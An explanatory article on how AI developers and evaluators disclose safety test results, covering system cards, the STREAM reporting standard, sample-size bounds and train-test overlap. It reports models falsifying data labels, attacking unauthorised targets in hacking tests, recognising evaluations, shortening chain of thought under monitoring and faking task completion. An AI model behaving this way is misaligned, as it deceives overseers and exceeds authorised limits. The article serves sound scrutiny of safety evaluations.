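# Disclosure practices in AI safety reports: limitations, data overlap, sample-size bounds and withdrawn claims

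## What AI safety reports claim and what readers need to check them

AI safety reports describe how an AI model behaves, what harm it could do and how well its safeguards work. The companies that build the most capable models write most of these reports, and outside organisations that test the models write the rest. Few readers can repeat the tests, so they depend on what the writers chose to disclose, including how they ran a test, what it could not show and how much of the test material the model had been trained on. Disclosure practices are the habits and rules that govern those choices, and readers need some understanding of them before relying on a claim like "the model showed no deceptive behaviour in 200 tests".

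### System cards, risk reports and evaluators' reports

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer's own staff write it. For example, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, the day it announced the model's release. The card covers topics including medical advice, hacking ability and whether the model stays within the limits its users set. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the statute known as SB 53, now requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model (roughly, one of the most capable of its time). A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains this information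 satisfies the requirement.

A risk report presents an argument, based on evidence, that one or more models pose a stated level of risk. Under its voluntary safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is to produce one every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models and any internal model that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Staff experts draft the report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then approve it, judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what it means for development and deployment. The board and an oversight trust receive it afterwards. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so the decision to continue with a model depends on the report's argument. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic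 (2026) said it started with a narrower kind, the sabotage risk report, because it was finding it harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked.

An evaluator's report comes from an organisation outside the developer, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the nonprofit METR or the testing group Apollo Research. Some evaluators test the model themselves and some review what the developer wrote. The results may appear separately or as a few paragraphs inside a system card, as UK AISI's and Apollo's findings on OpenAI's Astra did. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that evaluators usually get access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and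 publication of the work.

Executives use these documents to decide on a release. Brundage and colleagues name users, policymakers, investors and insurers as people outside the company who need to know whether promised safeguards exist. Journalists and critics read the documents too. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* drew on the Astra card to describe the model, and the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* disputes the card's main evidence. Many of these readers will see only the summary, or somebody else's summary of it.

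### From a test to a sentence

The claim about 200 tests is invented, but the steps that lead to it are ordinary. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model misleads users. Its staff write 200 simulated office tasks, each with a problem such as a missing file or a program that will not run. A deceptive model would claim to have finished the task instead of reporting the problem.

These tasks are the test data, which testers use to measure the model. The training data are the text and practice tasks from which the model learned. Much of the practice is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader cannot distinguish a finished task from a convincing claim to have finished one, training will reward the convincing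 claim, which is one reason to test for deception.

Models trained in this way usually write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer or action. In the example, a second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and the final message from each run and marks the run as deceptive or honest. A result of zero deceptive runs therefore means that the monitor recognised none as deceptive. The monitor's success depends on monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect what the model is doing and why. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. Monitorability varies between models, and OpenAI reported a substantial decrease for Astra. In one evaluation, OpenAI also found that telling the model about a monitor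 could lead it to shorten its chain of thought disproportionately.

Testers also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Weak elicitation can hide much of a model's ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an old example from security testing. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. The office tasks have a similar weakness if the model loses nothing by being honest in any of them, because almost any model would then appear honest.

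A finding about one monitor and one set of tasks can turn into a claim about the model when people summarise it, even if nobody makes anything up. For example, a researcher might write in the body of a report that a monitor found no deception in 200 simulated office tasks, run at one reasoning setting on a near-final version of the model. The summary might shorten this to "the model showed no deceptive behaviour in 200 tests", and the launch announcement might shorten it further.

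### Four questions about the claim

Readers can recover much of what a shortened claim leaves out by asking where the report states the limitation, how closely the tests resemble the training data, what failure rate can be ruled out after 200 tests with no failures, and what the developer will do if the claim proves unsupported. A report can answer these questions by placing limitations beside the claim, stating how much the test and training data overlap, giving an upper bound on the failure rate that reflects the number of tests, and withdrawing claims that the evidence does not support.

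Readers can miss a caveat that doesn't appear beside the result it limits. OpenAI tested Astra with a honeypot, a forbidden shortcut planted to see whether the model would take it, and Astra never attacked it. Beside that result in Astra's card, OpenAI wrote that a zero rate "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings", and explained that the test involved only two planted services in unusually hard hacking challenges. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI wrote of a similar test that the model went beyond its authorised target "in 0% of cases". A reader who stops at that sentence sees the zero rate but not the caveat about the two planted services. OpenAI also expanded the card's discussion of these limits on September 9, six days after publication, so earlier readers saw a shorter discussion.

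A clean result supports a narrower claim when the test resembles the training data. Suppose the developer had used the same office snags in reinforcement learning and penalised false claims of success. That would be sensible training, but the 200 tests would then show only that the model avoids such claims in familiar situations, and a customer's task may be unfamiliar. The plainest form of resemblance is train-test overlap, where the training data included test items or near copies of them. Population overlap is harder to spot because no item repeats, but the same source or procedure produced both sets. OpenAI stated that it built two of Astra's alignment tests after training had ended, which rules out identical items but not a shared procedure. It also disclosed that it built no training environments to target the honeypot test, but that training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions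 elsewhere.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo cited this and its own short testing window in concluding that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The observed rate is what the testers counted, here zero deceptive runs in 200. The true rate is the share of deceptive runs they would find if they could keep testing indefinitely in situations of the same kind. A model that deceives in one run in a hundred will still pass 200 independent tests without a flag about 13% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, 200 clean tests rule out only true rates above roughly 1.5% (three divided by the number of tests), and a rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 deceptions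 in a million tasks. This limit assumes that the monitor catches every deceptive run and that the tests are independent. If the monitor catches only half of the deceptive runs, the limit doubles to 3%. If the 200 tests were 20 tasks run ten times each, they may provide much less information than 200 independent tests.

In one simulated research task, Apollo caught Astra falsifying data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 200 runs would have had about a 71% chance of seeing no falsification.

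The 1.5% limit applies only to runs "of the same kind", meaning the invented office tasks and situations that resemble them, because a model's rate of misconduct depends on the situation. UK AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Similarly, OpenAI selected its coding tests to provoke dishonesty and says it does not expect the observed rates to match those in everyday use.

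Finally, readers need to know how a developer handles errors found after publication. If an engineer discovers that the monitor crashed on 80 of the 200 runs and recorded each crash as honest, the developer can correct the figure openly, replace it silently or leave it alone. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of the Astra card, and on September 22 used it to announce corrected health scores after finding a misconfigured evaluation. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. An honest error about office tasks might fall outside the ban both because of that exemption and because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the statute provides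 no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

### Why behaviour is harder to check than a score

Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public set of mathematics problems and compare the score with the developer's figure. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a large discrepancy will be apparent. Overlap with the training data can make the score unreliable, but readers can at least inspect the questions.

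Outsiders usually have much less information for checking the claim about deception. They can't look for overlap without the training data or see what the monitor missed without the transcripts. They may also lack access to the model as it was tested. OpenAI ran many of Astra's alignment tests without the safeguards that surround the commercial product, so a customer who repeated them would be testing a different system. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose on that subject and found that the disclosures rest mainly on private tests and configurations, which third parties can hardly replicate. Even evaluators with special access can't always see what they need. Apollo compared Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the chain of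 thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that more access would not solve the problem. They write that a honeypot can expose a badly behaved model but can never provide robust evidence of a well-behaved one, since a sophisticated system might recognise the test and act differently elsewhere. This objection is serious when the worry is deliberate concealment, but it has less force against carelessness. Carelessness involves no motive to behave better only under observation, so a large, varied sample of realistic tasks does provide evidence against that kind of failure. OpenAI's simulation on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff is evidence of this sort. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misconduct. The comparison is informative, though it depends on a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

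### The pressures against saying more

Developers have good reasons to publish less than a careful reader would like. Brundage and colleagues, who want outside auditors to see far more, accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. Davies and Bearman would share raw chains of thought only with qualified third parties, because competitors could train their own models on them and because they sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Publishing test scenarios also has a drawback, since they can end up in the training data of later models.

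Under both Anthropic's policy and California's statute, developers may make redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, but are expected to disclose and justify them, at least in general terms. Outside readers can't easily tell whether a redaction protects the public or spares the company embarrassment.

Long reports are also harder for readers to use. The Astra card runs to about 248,000 characters, as long as a short book. Describing each test more fully would make it longer and make readers less likely to reach the caveat that matters. Time pressure makes this worse, because the report is due when the model ships and a developer that waits for better evidence may lose ground to one that does not. Apollo had three days with Astra, and the chain of thought was visible for only two of them.

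Disclosure can also harm a developer's reputation. When OpenAI disclosed Astra's reduced monitorability, journalists and a US senator took up the issue. Davies and Bearman see this as a sign that disclosure gives developers a reputational reason to keep monitorability from declining, though they concede that OpenAI released the model anyway. A rival could instead conclude that it is safer to measure or disclose less. It would have less reason to do so if every developer had to report the same things, which is much of the argument for reporting standards such as STREAM.

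## STREAM: a reporting standard compared with three 2025 model reports

STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a checklist of 28 things a developer should disclose about its tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues introduced it as a voluntary standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025. They argued that developers were citing test results to support important claims about risk while often leaving out basic details of how they had run the tests. Several of the authors work for organisations that test models, including METR and SecureBio, and SecureBio makes one of the benchmarks discussed below.

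### How the authors built it

STREAM co-author Luca Righetti, of the research institute GovAI, had already written a checklist for analysing such reports. The three lead authors each extended it separately, then merged their drafts and took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then scored two recent reports with a near-final version, and the authors adjusted the wording in response.

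Because developers might comply only superficially, STREAM replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether it states that someone independent reviewed the answer key. STREAM also removed or changed criteria that experts flagged as too sensitive. A developer can withhold a hazardous detail without losing marks if it shares the detail with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body attests to it in the report. This partly answers the objection that biological tests are too dangerous to describe.

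The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It doesn't fully cover red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous output from a model, or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A model report must include the required information itself, even if the benchmark's makers have published it elsewhere.

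STREAM also measures only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report could meet every criterion while describing badly flawed tests, as long as readers could find the flaws by reading it, so they warn against using a score to judge whether a model is safe.

### The criteria, group by group

A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and the full point for giving further details. Three criteria concern the threat. The developer must identify the capability under test and the kind of attacker it might help, for example a small group with no more than undergraduate training in science. It must state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. It must also print a sample question with an answer.

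Nine criteria cover how the test is built and marked. The developer should report the number of questions, the answer format and the source of the answer key, and explain any departure from the benchmark designers' recommended method. Six of the nine apply only to open-ended answers. If people mark these answers, the developer should report the markers' qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If another model marks them, the developer should name it and say whether anyone compared its marks with a human's.

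The next three concern elicitation. The developer identifies the model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. Safeguards matter because a model that refuses a dangerous question scores zero on it but still has the knowledge, which an attacker may find a way to extract.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report average or maximum scores, a measure of uncertainty, and any results from other testing conditions. They favour the maximum because a single dangerous answer can matter more than a harmless average. Under five further criteria, developers should report how human experts did on the same test or, if they have no human scores, explain why and say what readers should compare the model with instead.

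The last five criteria apply once to the whole report and concern interpretation. They cover the conclusion and its evidence, the results that would have changed that conclusion, a forecast of how the model's performance may improve in the coming months, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement about the results. According to STREAM, a report that misses full marks on any of the 28 criteria gives too little information for independent scrutiny.

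### Sample size, uncertainty, limitations and overlap

The demands that bear most directly on a claim like "no deceptive behaviour in 200 tests" are these:

| Matter | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | State "the number of unique questions or other items" | If the developer used part of a test, give the original number and how it chose the part |
| Uncertainty | Give "an appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty", such as a confidence interval | Also give the number of runs, and put the figures in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph |
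| Limitations | No separate demand | Where applicable, note "any major limitations to an evaluation's threat relevance" |
| Link to the conclusion | State the conclusion about capability and risk, and its effect on the developer's decisions | Explain "the degree to which specific evaluations contributed to this conclusion", and describe other important evidence |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Describe the results or other evidence | State whether the developer registered this interpretation in advance |
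| Train-test overlap | No criterion | No criterion |

A developer can meet the sample-size criterion with a very small test, because it has to disclose the sample size but not justify it. The developer also chooses the uncertainty measure. This could be a problem when a model fails every question, because the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, however few questions there are. A scorer would have to decide whether that measure was "appropriate". An upper confidence bound would be more useful, because in that case it shrinks only as the number of questions grows.

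STREAM's criterion also doesn't make clear what kind of uncertainty a developer should report for repeated runs. STREAM gives an invented example in which a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Such an interval could describe how much the score varies when the model retakes the same questions, or how much it would vary on new questions of the same kind. Readers usually care about the new questions.

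The requirement to report limitations is weaker than it looks because it applies only "where applicable". McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders will often be unable to see when a developer has ignored such a requirement, so the omission may not affect the score. The requirement applies to the summary of each test, which should put the caveat close to the result, but it does not cover the top of the report or a launch announcement.

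None of the 28 criteria in STREAM's checklist covers whether the test questions were in the model's training data. This may be partly because the tests it covers measure whether a model could help with a weapon. A model that has memorised the answers will seem more capable than it is, so overlap makes a developer's claim of low capability harder to sustain. In tests of good behaviour, such as the office tasks that test for deception, overlap makes the model look safer than it is, so anyone extending STREAM to those tests would need to add a criterion for overlap.

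### Three reports against the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applies STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. Reed and colleagues chose these companies partly because their reports were among the most detailed available, and note that some other developers had released no report on their main model or too little to compare.

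All three had helped to write STREAM, so they were judging companies by their own standard. For most tests, two of them separately scored each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle differences, in a few cases by majority vote. The companies' safety teams saw the assessments and could object before the assessments became final. Only one analyst did the first reading of the Gemini report, because time was short.

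The comparison used 23 criteria rather than 28, presumably because some are alternatives that depend on whether people or software marked the test and whether it had a human comparison. For 16 of the 23, at least one report earned at least partial credit on some test, and for eight of those, at least one report earned full credit. The reporting on any single test met fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory-protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

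No report met the other seven criteria, which included providing a sample question, giving full details of elicitation, and stating concretely which results would have changed the conclusion.

The three companies reported results differently even on the same benchmark. All of them used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but omitted human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic included those scores but gave no labelled confidence intervals.

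The o3 report shows how a test's format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI ran the virology test as ordinary multiple choice, with one correct option per question, and said so. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model must find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format had reached its ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have flagged a departure from it, but it could have warned readers that the format might understate differences between models.

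The Gemini 2.5 Pro report lacked a human comparison. Google DeepMind plotted the model's scores on six benchmarks beside those of earlier Gemini models, which showed improvement but gave little sense of the level reached. STREAM added published expert scores and found that Gemini scored higher than the experts on three benchmarks and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons is uneven, since the virology experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, the expert scores raise the question of why the company concluded that the model lacked the dangerous capability.

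The authors acknowledge that three reports from a few months of 2025 may not represent those companies' reporting, let alone the industry's. They add that reasonable people could score some criteria differently, that other kinds of risk and test may show other patterns, and that reporting seems to have become more detailed over time. The companies' later reports need to be scored separately, including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which appeared a month after the comparison.

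### Do the results support the conclusions?

Four months before the comparison, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made a broader complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Stein-Perlman argues that the companies publish strong scores on dangerous tasks, conclude that the capability is absent or below their threshold, and rarely explain how the scores support that conclusion.

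His clearest case is o3. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implied they couldn't yet do so. But OpenAI called one of its four biological tests nearly saturated because o3 did so well on it, and o3 matched or substantially beat the human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thinks these results, if anything, suggest that o3 had the capability. OpenAI didn't explain what results would have convinced it that o3 did.

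He makes a similar objection to Anthropic, which applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 than to the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests determined which safeguards to apply. He calls the threshold on one set of bioweapons questions absurd. Outsiders have little way to judge this, because the set is private and, as Reed and colleagues point out, Anthropic published no sample from its 33 questions.

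Google DeepMind offered more of an argument than he acknowledges. According to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the knowledge tested by the multiple-choice questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. If so, a low score would be reassuring, but a high score would not show whether the model could help someone cause such harm. Gemini's scores were high, so the conclusion had to rest on the judgment of specialists who read its answers to open-ended questions. They found that the model did not "consistently or completely" help with all the key steps. They may well be right, but the company published no scores or threshold for this part of the assessment.

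Stein-Perlman also complains that the companies' elicitation is often weak. He cites a benchmark of AI research tasks on which Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude Sonnet, although METR had got 0.51 from the same model on the same subset of tasks. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman accepts that there may be a good reason for the gap, but wants the company to give it.

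### From 0.15 to 0.72

Stein-Perlman's most striking example involves the same benchmark, RE-Bench, which consists of seven machine-learning tasks that would each take a skilled person several hours. A score of 1 means matching a good human-written solution. By his account, Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

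Both methods are reasonable. If a model solves a task on one try in ten, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 65% of the time. The single-attempt rate is a fair guide to what a user gets from an unsupervised run, but the rate over several attempts is a better guide if the user can easily pick out the best result, as is often possible with code. A safety assessment should probably give more weight to the higher rate, because its purpose is to find out what someone could get from the model.

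In the May 2025 version of its card, Google DeepMind gives the score as 0.73 and says in an update note that it was recalculated "using METR's methodology". The note omits the old figure, so readers can't tell from it that the score had risen almost fivefold. The company still concluded that Gemini had not reached the capability level for automating AI research, and had probably not reached the level for greatly speeding up that research.

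That conclusion may be correct. RE-Bench covers only some of the skills that AI research requires, and the company had left out two tasks that need internet access. But the reason it gave was the model's poor performance, which the card puts at roughly 10–30% of the experts'. If 0.73 were 10–30% of the experts' score, the experts would have to average between 2.4 and 7.3 on the same scale. More likely, the percentages describe single attempts or were left over from before the recalculation. Google DeepMind compares its results with internal alert thresholds, but the card doesn't state the threshold for this benchmark. Readers therefore can't tell whether 0.73 was well below it or how high a score would have changed the conclusion.

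### How well the complaint holds up

No company replied under Stein-Perlman's post, but other forum users did. One defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that a model can pass current tests and still be of little practical help, because real work requires long memory and continued learning and the tests don't. This is a reasonable defence of setting the bar high, but it also means that passing the tests reveals little about how dangerous a model is. A developer relying on them would need to explain what other evidence it had. The same user thought Anthropic should have been more open about its reasoning.

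Another user claimed that Sonnet 4 could already find previously unknown software flaws and blamed the companies' weaker results on poor elicitation. That would support the complaint, but the user gave no details that others could check.

Stein-Perlman himself made the most sceptical comment. He doubted that test results much affect what companies do, in which case better reporting would change little. Two of his examples suggest that the results have some effect. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and gave it stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind found that Gemini had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

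Developers can also object that they weigh many kinds of evidence together, so any single threshold would be artificial and might prove wrong. Reed and colleagues take this seriously and ask only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk, which the developer could revise openly as it learned more. This request seems modest, particularly as OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally.

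On balance, the complaint about missing explanations is well supported. The later comparison used a fixed rubric, gave the companies a chance to object, and still found no report that concretely described what would have overturned its conclusion. The complaint about elicitation has weaker support, since Stein-Perlman describes his examples as cherry-picked and says that public information doesn't permit a systematic analysis. Neither complaint shows that the models were dangerous, because a company can reach a correct conclusion and explain it badly.

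### Who tested the model, and what the law requires

STREAM contains little about the testers' independence. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each report disclose who did the testing, how the developer chose and paid them, what access they had, who reviewed the work, and what its assumptions and limitations were.

They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine such components, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Limitations scored highest, at 1.30, though most reports discussed them in general terms instead of tying them to particular choices of method. Access and resources averaged 0.35, and information on how the developer selected and paid the testers averaged 0.15. As with STREAM, the scores reflect openness, not quality, so a report that admitted to having no outside review, and justified it, would get full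 marks for that component.

Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including regulations and company policies, and found that most gave no guidance on rigorous reporting. McCaslin and colleagues note that dangerous-capability tests are a key component of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but this doesn't settle how much of each test the public sees. The summaries that California's SB 53 requires can be much less detailed than a report that meets STREAM. The statute's ban on misleading statements might apply to a developer that hid a damaging score, but one that honestly reported a score of 0.15 from single attempts, when another method would have given 0.72, could probably rely on the good-faith exemption.

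## How much of the test was in the training data: an audit of 30 models

STREAM has no criterion for train-test overlap, although often only the developer has the data needed to measure it. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) audited what 30 developers had disclosed about overlap for one model each. They found enough information to judge overlap for nine of the models.

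Researchers used to split a single dataset into training and test sets, so they could keep the two apart. Developers of language models now gather their own training data, largely from the web, and often keep it private. Other people write the tests and often publish them online, where web crawlers can collect them. Many tests also reuse public text, such as Wikipedia articles, that is probably already in the training data. A developer may also store the questions that testers send to one model and train the next model on them.

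The audit's main example is GPT-4. OpenAI reported excellent results on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and claimed there was no contamination (overlap with the training data that spoils a test). Zhang and colleagues cite a later check, posted on Twitter, in which GPT-4 solved all ten pre-2021 problems and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, but such a large difference is hard to explain without overlap.

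### How the audit chose and scored the models

Zhang and colleagues started from a public leaderboard for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and added other models they considered influential. For each developer, they took the latest flagship model with published results on public tests, counting only results released before September 2024. The audit therefore covers old models and describes practice as it was two years ago.

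The auditors searched each developer's papers, reports and website for terms such as "contamination" and "overlap", then read the passages they found. A model scored 1 if its training data were public, since anyone could then measure the overlap. It also scored 1 if the developer had published specific overlap figures and clearly described its method. Otherwise it scored 0, and the auditors invited the developer to correct them or supply more information.

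Four of the nine successful models had open training data: AI2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Together AI's RedPajama-INCITE and BigCode's StarCoder 2. The other five developers kept their data private but disclosed the following:

| Developer and model | Method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Matching short strings of characters | 6 of the 8 public test sets it reported |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Matching sequences of eight tokens | 15 test sets |
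| Alibaba, Qwen2 | Matching sequences of 13 tokens | 8 of 14 test sets |
| Writer, Palmyra X V3 | Running the auditors' own script | 27 test sets, with some overlap in 13 |
| Apple, Apple Intelligence | Removing matching documents before training | 12 of 24 test sets |

Google had reported on overlap for Gemini 1.5 Pro but gave too little detail about its method. The remaining 20 developers had published no analysis. Three of the nine models received their score only after the auditors contacted their developers. Alibaba and Writer then released figures, and Apple specified which tests it had filtered for.

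A score of 1 is a low bar because Zhang and colleagues chose not to grade the methods, which they describe as inconsistent, opaque and often not comprehensive. GPT-4 passed the audit even though its Codeforces result is their main example of a misleading claim. They write that overlap statistics would have made the problem clear, but OpenAI published an overlap analysis for GPT-4, so publishing some figures evidently isn't enough to expose such a problem.

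### What the authors ask for, and the alternatives

Zhang and colleagues want any developer that reports results on public tests to release its training data or publish overlap figures for those tests. They compare this to the expectation that statisticians publish confidence intervals with their results. The developer would choose the method, as it already chooses which tests to report.

A developer can do this without revealing its data. The authors propose a protocol in which outsiders supply the test questions and a script, the developer runs the script on its private data, and the outsiders combine the resulting scores and publish the totals. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others adopted the protocol. The authors blame a lack of incentives. The computing required may also deter developers, since the script has to process several terabytes of text.

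One could instead try to write tests that the training data can't contain. Keeping the questions private makes leaks much less likely, but readers have to rely on whoever holds them to judge whether the test is good. Questions written after a model's training ended are safe for that model, but perhaps not for the next one, and replacing them regularly makes it harder to compare models over time. Some test authors add a canary string, a unique marker that developers can use to exclude the document from training. But people often copy the questions without the marker, and a model that knows the marker may have learned it from a page that only discusses it. Zhang and colleagues consider all these measures useful checks on a developer's figures, but not replacements for them.

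### From matching words to a clean score

Most developers measure overlap by looking for identical sequences of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. An unbroken sequence of n tokens is called an n-gram, and 13 is a common choice for n. A small n produces matches by chance, while a large n misses copies with small changes.

The developer searches the training data for every n-gram in the test, then decides how much matching text makes an item "overlapping". The strictest rule counts an item if a single n-gram matches. Other rules use the share of the item that matches. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a 12-word sentence and three-word sequences, treating each word as one token. Three of the sentence's ten sequences match, so the overlap is 30% by sequences. Those three cover seven of the 12 words, so the overlap is 58% by words. With a threshold of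 50%, the sentence would count as overlapping by words but not by sequences.

Finally, the developer scores the overlapping and clean items separately. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 200 overlap with the training data. The model answers 90% of the overlapping items correctly and 60% of the clean ones. That makes 180 plus 480, or 660, correct answers, so the headline score is 66%, but the score on clean items is 60%.

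The clean score is usually the better estimate of how the model would do on new questions, provided that the two groups are equally hard. But well-known questions are more likely to appear in training data and may also be easier. If they are easier, the model would have done better on them anyway, and the clean score would be too low.

A developer needs to publish both the headline score and the clean score, because readers can't work out the clean score from the headline score and the amount of overlap. If a model scored 66% and 200 items overlapped, readers can calculate that the clean score is at least 57.5%, the figure if the model got every overlapping item right, but they can't tell whether it is 58% or 66%.

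### What matching gets wrong

A single overlap figure combines harmless matches with more serious ones. In one large public collection of training text, Zhang and colleagues found sequences that also appeared in tests but were only the letters of the alphabet, the name of a camera lens or a stock phrase from law-school admission questions. Other matches reproduced the core of a mathematics problem, which a model could memorise. Apple tried to exclude harmless matches by ignoring sequences that occurred more than about 1,000 times.

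Missed matches are more serious. Matching exact words doesn't catch translations, summaries or paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 research that found substantial overlap in data already filtered with OpenAI's method. Synthetic training data can cause the same problem. If the model that wrote the data has seen the test, it may produce the same questions with new names and numbers.

In the example above, suppose that 100 of the 800 "clean" items were paraphrases of training questions and that the model got 90 of them right. It would then have answered only 390 of the 700 new items correctly, or about 56%. The published clean score of 60% would still be too high, and readers could not tell this from the overlap report.

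The result also depends on which training data the developer searches. Models learn from huge amounts of general text in pretraining, then from smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples and tasks. OpenAI's analysis for GPT-4 covered the pretraining data, while Alibaba's covered later stages too. The later stages matter most for a test of honesty or obedience because developers train those habits then.

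### Looking for overlap from outside

Outsiders without the training data have tried to detect overlap from the model itself. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions. A published test is a file with its questions in a fixed order, but they could usually be shuffled without changing the test. A model that has memorised the file should assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders, whereas a model that has never seen the file should not.

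A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a tester can compare the probability of the published file with those of many shuffled versions. If only luck were involved, the published order would have a higher probability than all of 99 shuffled ones 1 time in 100. Stronger evidence would take far more shuffling, so Oren and colleagues also divided the file into short blocks. In each block, they compared the probability of the published order with the average for shuffled orders, then combined the differences in a standard statistical test.

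To test the method, they trained a small model on Wikipedia text containing ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The method easily detected the sets planted ten times or more, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four publicly available models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

The method limits false accusations by setting the rate of false alarms in advance. A negative result is much less informative, because the method detects a file only if the model was trained on it in its published order, and can miss shuffled or paraphrased copies. Zhang and colleagues add that a developer could train its model to avoid revealing what was in its training data.

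Later research has cast doubt on membership inference, a related family of methods for testing whether a particular document was in the training data. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) says the task is inherently hard because large models are usually trained on each document only once. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that small changes in wording can alter the result. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that the leading methods did worse than simple ones that did not use the model at all. The leading methods' apparent successes may therefore have come from differences between the documents in the training data and those outside it.

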